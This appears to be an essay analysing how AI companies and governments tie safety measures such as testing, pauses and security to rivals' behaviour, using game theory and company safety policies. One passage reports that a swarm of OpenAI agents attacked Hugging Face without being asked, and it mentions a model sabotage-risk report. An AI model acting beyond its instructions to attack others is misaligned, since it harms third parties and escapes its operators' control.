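# Waiting for rivals: conditional reciprocity and unilateral safety measures under international competition

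## Acting alone, acting together and fearing to fall behind

Conditional reciprocity means making a sacrifice only if others do the same. Suppose an AI company has a new model ready for release. Its engineers know that three more months of testing would make the model much less likely to help somebody carry out a large cyberattack, and such an attack would hurt everyone, including the company. But the nearest rival is about three months behind and has no plan to test for longer, so the company would probably lose its lead by waiting. It can do the extra testing anyway, or it can release the model now and say that it will test the next one for longer if the rival does too. Governments face the same sort of choice when they consider cutting a tariff or scrapping a class of weapon, and they now face it over AI.

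If the company tests for the extra months even though no rival has agreed to do the same, it takes a *unilateral measure*. If it does so partly because it hopes the rival will follow, it is *going first*. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to act, or to go on acting, only if named rivals do something comparable. The *matching condition* is what those rivals must do before the promise takes effect. Some AI companies now write such conditions into their safety policies. *Reciprocity-based delay* means postponing a measure because rivals have not yet committed to match it.

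Delay and conditional commitment often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The company could test now and promise to keep testing next year only if the rival joins in, which is a conditional commitment without delay. It could also delay without promising anything, by quietly dropping the idea because nobody else is testing. The rival would then never learn that the company might have tested if others had.

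People often confuse these options when they argue publicly about AI, especially a mutual pause and a unilateral one. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is mostly about this confusion. The supporter of a pause proposes that America negotiate an agreement with China that each side could check and enforce. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally, because China would race ahead. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China wouldn't sign, that it would cheat, or that a pause would lose the benefits of AI or take away the chatbots people already use, but gets the same reply every time. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter protests, citing the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom ask for a halt that other countries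 join.

Alexander wrote both sides of the dialogue, so it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is, but the mistake does seem to happen. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. As quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the statement does not call for any one country to stop alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by objecting to a unilateral moratorium, which it said would give China an enormous advantage. Still, Alexander's "almost nobody" is a little too strong. Some campaigners think that one country pausing alone would be safer than nobody pausing, because it would slow development worldwide.

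The supporter's position also has a gap that the dialogue doesn't address, because asking for a mutual pause doesn't settle what to do until one arrives. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories acknowledged no single company could risk slowing down alone. That position is consistent, but someone can hold it for years without taking any precautions.

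### Two games

Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is a claim about their payoffs. The numbers below, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms used in his Tanner Lectures, illustrate what that claim implies. They are company A's payoffs, and company B's mirror them. Restraint means taking the costly precaution, and racing means skipping it.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
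|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Changing the 4 to a 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

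Stag hunt:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 2 | 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. A wants to hold back if it is sure that B will too, but races if it expects B to race. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because neither company gains by being the only one to switch.

Fear alone can therefore start a race that neither side wants. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which the United States is on the verge of building a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. But this calculation takes the 20% as fixed. If some promise to China could bring that figure below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

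Suppose A announces, before either company has moved, that it will restrain itself if B does. In the stag hunt, B has good reason to believe this, because once B has restrained itself, A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it. B therefore restrains itself, A does too, and the problem is solved in one exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma, B has much less reason to believe the same promise, because A would get 4 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. Knowing this, B races.

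Something else must then make A keep its promise. A penalty would be enough if it lowered A's payoff by more than 1. With that penalty, racing against a restrained B would give A less than 3, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Each company can either race every time, or restrain itself until the other races and then race in every later round. Two companies that follow the second policy get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all on average. A company that races against such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7. If both always race, they get 5 each, and a company that starts out restrained against one that always races gets 4. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (7.5 against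 7) and racing is the best reply to racing (5 against 4), so this is a stag hunt again. With these payoffs, this holds only if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

Repeated interaction is therefore a weak basis for restraint in a race with a finish line. The political scientist Robert Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, restates a standard argument that if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, or in the one before it, and so on back to the first. He adds that a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again. A state that expects superintelligence to decide everything is expecting a last round. Delays in detecting cheating also matter. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms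 can hide their internal systems for a time before release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Even in a stag hunt, a promise may not be enough. In the table above, A gets 2 from racing whatever B does, so it gains nothing by misleading B. Suppose instead that A gets 2.5 from racing while B holds back. The game is still a stag hunt, but an A that intends to race now wants B to hold back, and would promise restraint just to encourage that. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that agreement in a game like this conveys no information about what the players will do.

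Experiments partly support Aumann. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had people play simple two-player games of this family. Without communication, play settled on the worse equilibrium, and talking beforehand moved it towards the better one. But the effect of talking depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile where each player had a stake in what the other chose, as Aumann had argued. Charness, in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, got a more encouraging result, with messages producing coordination when the sender had to send one before choosing a move. AI developers look much more like the fragile case, because a company that intends to race would still want its rivals to slow down.

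This may be why Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, emphasize inspection. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. Inspection doesn't change the payoffs, but it shows each side whether the other is racing, which is the information they lack in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish any violations the inspectors found.

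So it matters which game the rivals are in, and researchers disagree. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show how small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into the other. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races against a restrained rival. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1, because they think the dangers are worse than racers suppose, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the 4 to a 3, arguing that a decisive lead over a close competitor would be hard to get and keep. Racing against a restrained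 rival is now no better than restraint, and with any lower payoff the game becomes a stag hunt. The numbers are only illustrations, but the crux is how much a side would actually gain by racing against a rival that had stopped.

Roussel and colleagues model how bad a loss of control would have to be for two states to pause rather than race, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states judge the harm from catastrophe to be small relative to the prize, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At a higher estimate of harm they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to, and at a very high estimate both pause whatever the other does. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

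Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with a different model. Their two firms care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the better firm's systems get ahead of it. At low risk, the only equilibrium is racing. At intermediate risk, racing and *pacing* (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development) are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because both assume that a disaster ruins the two rivals alike. A government that expected to avoid the worst damage would have different payoffs.

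Sometimes both sides do better when both race than when both hold back. Game theorists call this game Deadlock, and it presents no dilemma. Payoffs within each round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) follow this order before accumulated risk is counted. In a Deadlock, offering to hold back if the other side does is useless because neither side wants both to hold back.

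### This for that, or a general habit of return

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a match, a practical difficulty that the tables don't show. The main point of Keohane's article, the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity, bears on this. *Specific reciprocity* is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In *diffuse reciprocity* the equivalence is looser, the partner may be a whole group, and the exchange depends largely on norms of obligation. Keohane took the idea partly from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties spell out the benefits and need no trust, with social exchange, where favours follow one another within a general pattern of obligation.

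In the opening example, three months of testing in return for three months of testing would be specific reciprocity. A company that publishes a flaw in its own safeguards, expecting others in the industry to publish theirs some day, relies on diffuse reciprocity. It counts on the group continuing to function and doesn't keep track of who has reciprocated.

Keohane thought that neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation. Specific reciprocity makes it easier to identify a cheat, but the partners must agree on which sacrifices are equal. For example, they may disagree about whether three months of testing by the leading company is worth three months by the company behind it. If each side rates its own sacrifice more highly, the measure can be delayed indefinitely. Diffuse reciprocity avoids this haggling but makes it hard to identify a member who takes without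 giving anything back.

Deliberate delay makes sense mainly under specific reciprocity, because it needs a particular rival who notices the offer and can act to obtain it. In a 1984 lecture that Keohane quotes, Arthur Dunkel, who ran the world trade agreement GATT, said it made no economic sense for a country to answer foreign trade barriers by burdening itself with its own. But he allowed that postponing tariff cuts might be worthwhile if it led other countries to make theirs sooner.

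### What the measure costs

By Dunkel's account, a tariff cut is good for the country that makes it even if no other country follows. Only some safety measures benefit an actor that adopts them alone, and it helps to sort them by how they affect the actor's position relative to its rivals.

Some safety measures benefit a company even if its rivals don't adopt them. Better protection against theft is probably the clearest case in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that present security cannot keep well-resourced states from stealing a company's models, and that a competitor who steals one may catch up immediately. On the five-level scale they cite, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by such a state. A company that tightens its security keeps a dangerous system out of other hands and protects its own lead. It would be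 strange to wait for rivals to do the same, and threatening to leave security weak until they did would put little pressure on them, since they would know that the company was mostly hurting itself.

Other measures cost money but don't put a company behind its rivals. A company might pay outsiders to examine a model while its own engineers work on the next one, or fund safety research that anybody can use. Fear of falling behind is no excuse for skipping these measures. The more ordinary temptation is to let somebody else pay for them. The distinction is blurry, because money spent on auditors can't be spent on chips, and a company short of cash may lose ground as a result.

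Other measures, such as the three months of testing or a pause in training, weaken a developer's competitive position. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as "a tax on capability", because checks and staged releases slow a developer down. An actor's *competitive loss* is what it loses to unrestrained rivals by restraining itself. Whether to act alone depends on how that loss compares with the measure's benefit when no rival matches it. For these measures, the loss depends on what rivals do. If both companies in the example test for three months, the leader keeps its lead and most of its competitive loss disappears. The two games are about measures of this sort.

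The same measure can fall under different headings for different actors. A three-month delay would erase the lead of the company in the example only because its rival is three months behind; a company a year ahead would keep most of its lead. Companies and governments also seldom offer measures one at a time. A developer might promise tighter security, outside examination and slower training, all on condition that its rivals do the same. Slower training is the only one of the three whose competitive disadvantage the rivals could remove by agreeing, and the developer could start on the other two immediately.

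## How companies and governments tie safety measures to their rivals

The main conditions in AI companies' published safety policies depend on what a model can do rather than on how rivals behave. In these *if-then commitments*, a company promises that if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, or even before training it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine companies whose policies contain thresholds for dangerous abilities, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

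OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for such a model. This commitment applies whatever Anthropic or a Chinese company is doing, so it amounts to a unilateral measure promised in advance.

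Anthropic used to make a broader promise of the same type. In May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. People who say that Anthropic once promised to pause are referring to this pledge.

If-then commitments have their own weakness, because the company that would bear the consequences of crossing a threshold also decides whether it has crossed it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one justification for dropping the old policy was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. There was some basis for this worry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before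 it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Such a judgement is a shaky basis for deciding whether to pause. That doesn't show that Anthropic shaded its answer, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

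### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework also has an *escape clause*, which lets a company relax a measure it has already promised if a rival behaves badly enough. The clause is based on marginal risk, meaning how much one company's model adds to the existing danger. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anybody attack a power grid. Safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model would then prevent fewer attacks, because attackers could use the rival's model instead.

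If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stricter.

This is a conditional commitment, but it involves no reciprocity-based delay, since OpenAI takes the precaution first and may relax it only if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's statement that, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement limits such adjustments, so the quotation alone makes the clause look looser than it is. Even with those limits, OpenAI would only have to keep its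 safeguards somewhat stronger than the careless rival's. If several companies had the same clause, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their requirements. The main obstacle would be the limit on overall risk, which each company would judge for itself.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine safety decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", which means similarly capable models from other companies and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The escape clause's three limits do not apply to this routine judgement. In principle, a rival's release of a model with weak safeguards could count in favour of releasing an OpenAI model without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

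The framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, explains recent pauses in if-then terms, with the company pausing "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

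Anthropic's clauses mostly start from the opposite position, committing the company to delay only under certain competitive conditions. They are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised several times afterwards. The wording here comes from version 3.4, which took effect in July.

One of them is a clause that applies when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed to reach that point, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The clause doesn't require rivals to agree to anything. Anthropic is promising restraint when delay would do little harm to its competitive position,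 since a company that is a year ahead can spend three months on testing and still lead. But a rival can end the delay by catching up, so the clause gives other companies no reason to slow down.

Another clause is a *precondition*, where rivals must act before the promise takes effect. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that "all competitors" who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can. A single careless competitor is enough to keep the promise from taking effect. If every company adopted only this clause, each would wait for the others to become careful first.

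These two clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is roughly what most people mean by an AI race. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation. It does write that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026 it revised the text to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, although a company has that freedom without a written policy.

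The clauses also apply to fewer models than they seem to, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" in terms of automating AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but couldn't do the research staff's jobs, would not by itself trigger either clause. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which competitive situation it is in.

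Anthropic's third promise covers cheaper precautions. If a competitor introduces one that is significantly better than Anthropic's own version, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### When a measure works only if everyone adopts it

Google DeepMind's version is vaguer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of AI models "a collective-action problem", because the social value of one company's protections is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied across the field". Its safety framework at the time also warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The current framework, introduced in April 2026, keeps the point about social value but no longer includes that warning.

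The deleted sentence was a condition, if a loose one. The remaining text explains how much good the measure does and leaves open what Google DeepMind would do if its rivals refused to join in. The condition and the explanation are easy to confuse, and a company could move from "this works best if everyone does it" to "we'll do it when everyone does" without ever announcing a decision.

The explanation also seems more convincing about society than about the company. If other developers leave equally powerful models unguarded, a thief will steal one of those, and Google DeepMind's efforts will not make the public much safer. They would still protect the company's own lead.

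The strongest security is a harder case because it is expensive. Anthropic recommends protection at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale for the whole industry, but in its own plan it promises only ambitious research on security. It adds that developers wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their models if they were all under a credible safety regime. An agreement would make security cheaper as well as more useful, because each company would have fewer capable attackers to defend against.

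Where a measure really needs many participants, a neater device is the *threshold pledge*, which binds nobody until enough others have signed. The best-known American example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which states promise to give their presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationally. The promise takes effect only "when states cumulatively possessing a majority of the electoral votes have enacted this agreement", so a state can join early without risking being the only one to change its rules.

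Under a threshold pledge, unlike Anthropic's precondition, nobody has to go first, because everyone who has signed becomes bound at the same moment. The test is a count of signatures, whereas Anthropic relies on its own assessment of how careful its competitors are. But a threshold pledge does nothing if the count falls one short, so the number the organisers set matters a lot.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

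Anthropic says it made the rewrite because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

The policy therefore has two lists. The first contains what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, logging all its critical AI development work, and publishing reports on the risks of its models. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Having two lists is better than making the entire package depend on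 rivals, because a reader can see which measures are conditional and which aren't.

Still, the reason doesn't quite justify the change. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". If the danger is that a careless rival will pull ahead during a pause, Anthropic could have kept the promise and reserved the right to drop it once that was happening. In the older versions, Anthropic had already warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, so the old pledge was less absolute than its reputation suggested.

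The argument about perverse incentives is a better reason for starting again, because an escape clause wouldn't have removed the temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. But the new policy contains a similar temptation, because Anthropic has to decide whether it has a "significant lead" and may go faster if it decides that it doesn't.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi disputes the assumption that a careful company does the most good near the front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. thezvi replies that Anthropic's race to the front also encourages everyone else to race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the example it sets is still far from adequate.

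He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he thinks the effect is weaker there. If a company that falls behind loses only some of its influence, then pausing alone does less damage than Anthropic's argument against it suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how much influence a company loses by dropping to second or third.

As People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the related argument in November 2026 that common standards would keep developers who put safety first from losing out to competitors. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*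 (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

OpenAI supported its case with its own recent pause in training, which it had begun without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The example only partly supports the argument, because it shows that acting alone requires sacrifice but also that a company under heavy competitive pressure can do it.

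### The letter and Amodei's three steps

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 diagnose the problem much as Anthropic does. They expect AI progress to accelerate when AI automates AI research, and write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They want the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for preparation for a slowdown, not for one to begin.

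So the signatories want mechanisms that would make conditional commitments possible later, but the letter itself contains no such commitment. None of the 1,224 signatories promised to do anything if a rival did the same, and neither did their employers by endorsing the letter. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Developing these mechanisms sacrifices little or none of anyone's lead, so there is no good reason to wait for China or for a competitor before starting.

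According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. The blogger supported the letter but thought the companies could do more by themselves in the meantime. He argued that moving staff and money from capabilities to safety would be "selfishly good" for each company even if it slowed capabilities a little, because he expected safer products to sell better. If he is right, the companies are overestimating how much at least some slowing would hurt them competitively. But this is only his estimate, and the companies know more about their sales than he does.

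In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The three steps of his plan depend on other people to very different degrees.

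| Step | What it involves | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing access like an employee's, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Nobody else's: Anthropic committed to it immediately |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Other frontier AI companies, and governments where the law gets in the way |
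| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Authoritarian governments, with some way to verify compliance |

The essay's central demand is to slow down, but the agreed limits that would slow development come in the second and third steps, which depend on what others do. The only unconditional step is inspection, and Anthropic could offer that without giving up its competitive position because letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company much.

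The inspection step is still useful if the companies are in a stag hunt, and Amodei calls it the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. But evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure its rivals only about Anthropic, and Anthropic learns nothing about them until they let evaluators in too. That is presumably why Amodei asked governments to require the same of every frontier company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the step, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its later agreements fall short of that.

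Anthropic made further moves alone after Amodei's steps. In October it announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At the end of November, Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in the general release of new frontier models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

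The international step has a difficulty that the other two lack. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", and Anthropic has argued separately that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Under an ordinary matching condition, both sides make the same sacrifice for the same benefit. If the United States and China slowed down equally, their sacrifices would be similar, but China would also be accepting that it stays behind. China might still find that worthwhile if it fears a catastrophe enough, but such an offer is harder to accept than "we'll stop if you stop". Amodei would not offer a mutual stop anyway, because he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, though he does want to talk to Beijing.

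### Governments

Governments cite competition as a reason not to regulate AI, but they are much less likely than companies to name a condition that a rival could meet. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is the clearest American statement. It describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning. It does not offer to slow down if China does. As written, this looks more like Deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma, because the government presents going fast as the goal rather than as a regrettable response to a rival's speed.

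A government's public position may not reveal its real preferences. It might talk as if it wanted only to win, perhaps to avoid looking weak before negotiations, even if it would accept mutual restraint. But its rivals can't respond to that willingness until it makes an offer.

The United States and China have made some progress on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House announced steps towards one, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. One country can't run a hotline alone, and having one doesn't slow either side down. It could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether either government would accept a limit on development.

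Britain is a different case, because no one expects its decisions to settle a race between the two largest powers. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it then postponed the bill. In early 2025 it explained that it was still refining its proposals and would consult the public. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that a bill would make the country less attractive to AI companies. If the sources were right, competition for investment was one reason for the delay, but the government's public explanation didn't make the bill conditional on what other countries did.

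Rivals had less to do with the European Union's delay of parts of its AI Act than people sometimes assume. The Act puts duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the EU has since done so. The Commission's specific reason was that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were late, as were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

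The proposal didn't make the duties depend on American or Chinese rules. Competitiveness was still part of the background, since the Commission presented the wider package as a way to cut costs for European businesses. But European standards bodies can finish late standards without help from the US or China, whereas a government that is waiting to feel competitive enough could wait for a very long time, and no rival could end the wait.

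## When waiting for a rival is rational

An actor that withholds a safety measure gives up whatever the measure would achieve now, in the hope that a rival will match it later. This is sometimes a good bet, and the simple calculation below illustrates what it depends on. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not come from a published model.

### What each choice is worth

In the earlier example, a company could test its new model for three more months. The *stand-alone value* of this testing, u, is what it is worth to the company if the rival never matches it, after all costs, including the competitive loss. This value can be negative. If the rival does match it, the company gains an extra m, partly because the rival's model is safer too and partly because the company gets its lead back.

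The company can test straight away, and f is the chance that the rival then follows. Or it can hold the testing back and offer to do it if the rival does the same, and w is the chance that the rival accepts. Bargaining takes time, during which untested models go on sale, so only a share d of the value is left when the rival says yes. If the rival says no, assume for now that the company drops the idea. Counting the case where nobody tests as zero, the two choices are worth:

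- Going first: u + f × m
- Waiting: d × w × (u + m)

Going first is therefore better when

u × (1 − d × w) > (d × w − f) × m

The left side is the stand-alone value the company expects to lose by waiting. On the right, d × w − f is the *leverage from waiting*, or how much more likely the rival is to act if the company holds the measure back as an offer instead of acting at once, adjusted for the value lost by delay.

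Suppose a match is worth 10 (m = 10), delay reduces that value by a tenth (d = 0.9), and the rival has a 40% chance of accepting an offer (w = 0.4) and a 10% chance of following an example (f = 0.1). The leverage from waiting is then 0.26.

| Stand-alone value (u) | Going first | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.96 |
| −2 | −1.0 | 2.88 |

When u is −2, testing first is worse than doing nothing, while an offer still has a decent chance of a good result. In the middle row, testing is worth doing even if the rival never joins in, but the company does almost twice as well by waiting because a match is worth ten times as much to it as the testing alone. Going first is the better choice only when u is above about 4.

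These results are sensitive to the guesses about the rival. If u is 1 and only one number changes at a time, waiting stays ahead as long as w is above about 20%, f is below about 30% and d is above about 45%. The company could lose half of the value to delay and still do better by waiting. The result here depends most on whether an offer moves the rival more than an example would, and nobody in the AI industry knows the difference to within 10 percentage points.

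A w of 40% is also harder to reach than it sounds. The rival has to hear the offer, be able to meet the condition, believe the company will keep its side of the deal, and prefer the deal to carrying on as before. If each of these steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 41%. A company that delays without telling anyone fails at the first step, so its waiting is worth nothing.

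Conditions that several rivals must all meet are even worse. Suppose the company will test only if three rivals all agree. If each has an independent 40% chance of agreeing, all three will agree only 6.4% of the time. With u at 1, waiting is then worth about 0.6, less than the company would get by testing alone with nobody following. Real rivals don't decide independently, since one acceptance may encourage the next, so 6.4% is probably too low. Still, the calculation is a reason to be suspicious of a condition like Anthropic's, which every competitor with a highly capable model has to meet.

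The type of game also affects f, which is close to zero in a prisoner's dilemma but could be high in a stag hunt. If f rises to 40%, the same as w, the leverage from waiting turns slightly negative, and the company should go first unless testing alone would cost it more than about 0.6. So if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, the case for waiting is weaker, provided the rival can see what the first mover is doing.

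Delay can also make a deal impossible, rather than just reducing its value by a steady fraction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced firms will pause to let safety research catch up only if their systems aren't too far ahead of it. Beyond a certain gap, both keep racing because a pause would mean too much lost growth and continuing danger. A company that keeps developing while it waits for a rival's answer could pass that point and lose the chance to make a deal.

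People also tend to assume, rather than work out, how much of a measure's benefit depends on a rival matching it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leading country whose follower is six months behind. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts that to 29%, and the same pause by both cuts it to 27%. Judged by the chance of catastrophe alone, almost all the benefit is stand-alone value, and a match adds two percentage points.

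That result relies on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes. The leader still finishes first after its pause, so the follower's less careful programme never gets through its most dangerous stage. If the follower carries on to the end, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%. The leader also cares about its lead, and the pause uses up all of it, because the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan offers the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk. Still, they show that whether "it only works if everyone does it" is true depends on the numbers, and that it can be false even for a pause.

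### Why a rival may not believe the threat

The formula for waiting assumes that the company drops the testing if the rival refuses. That is true when u is −2, but when u is 1 the company has no reason to drop it, because testing alone still brings in 1 and not testing brings in nothing.

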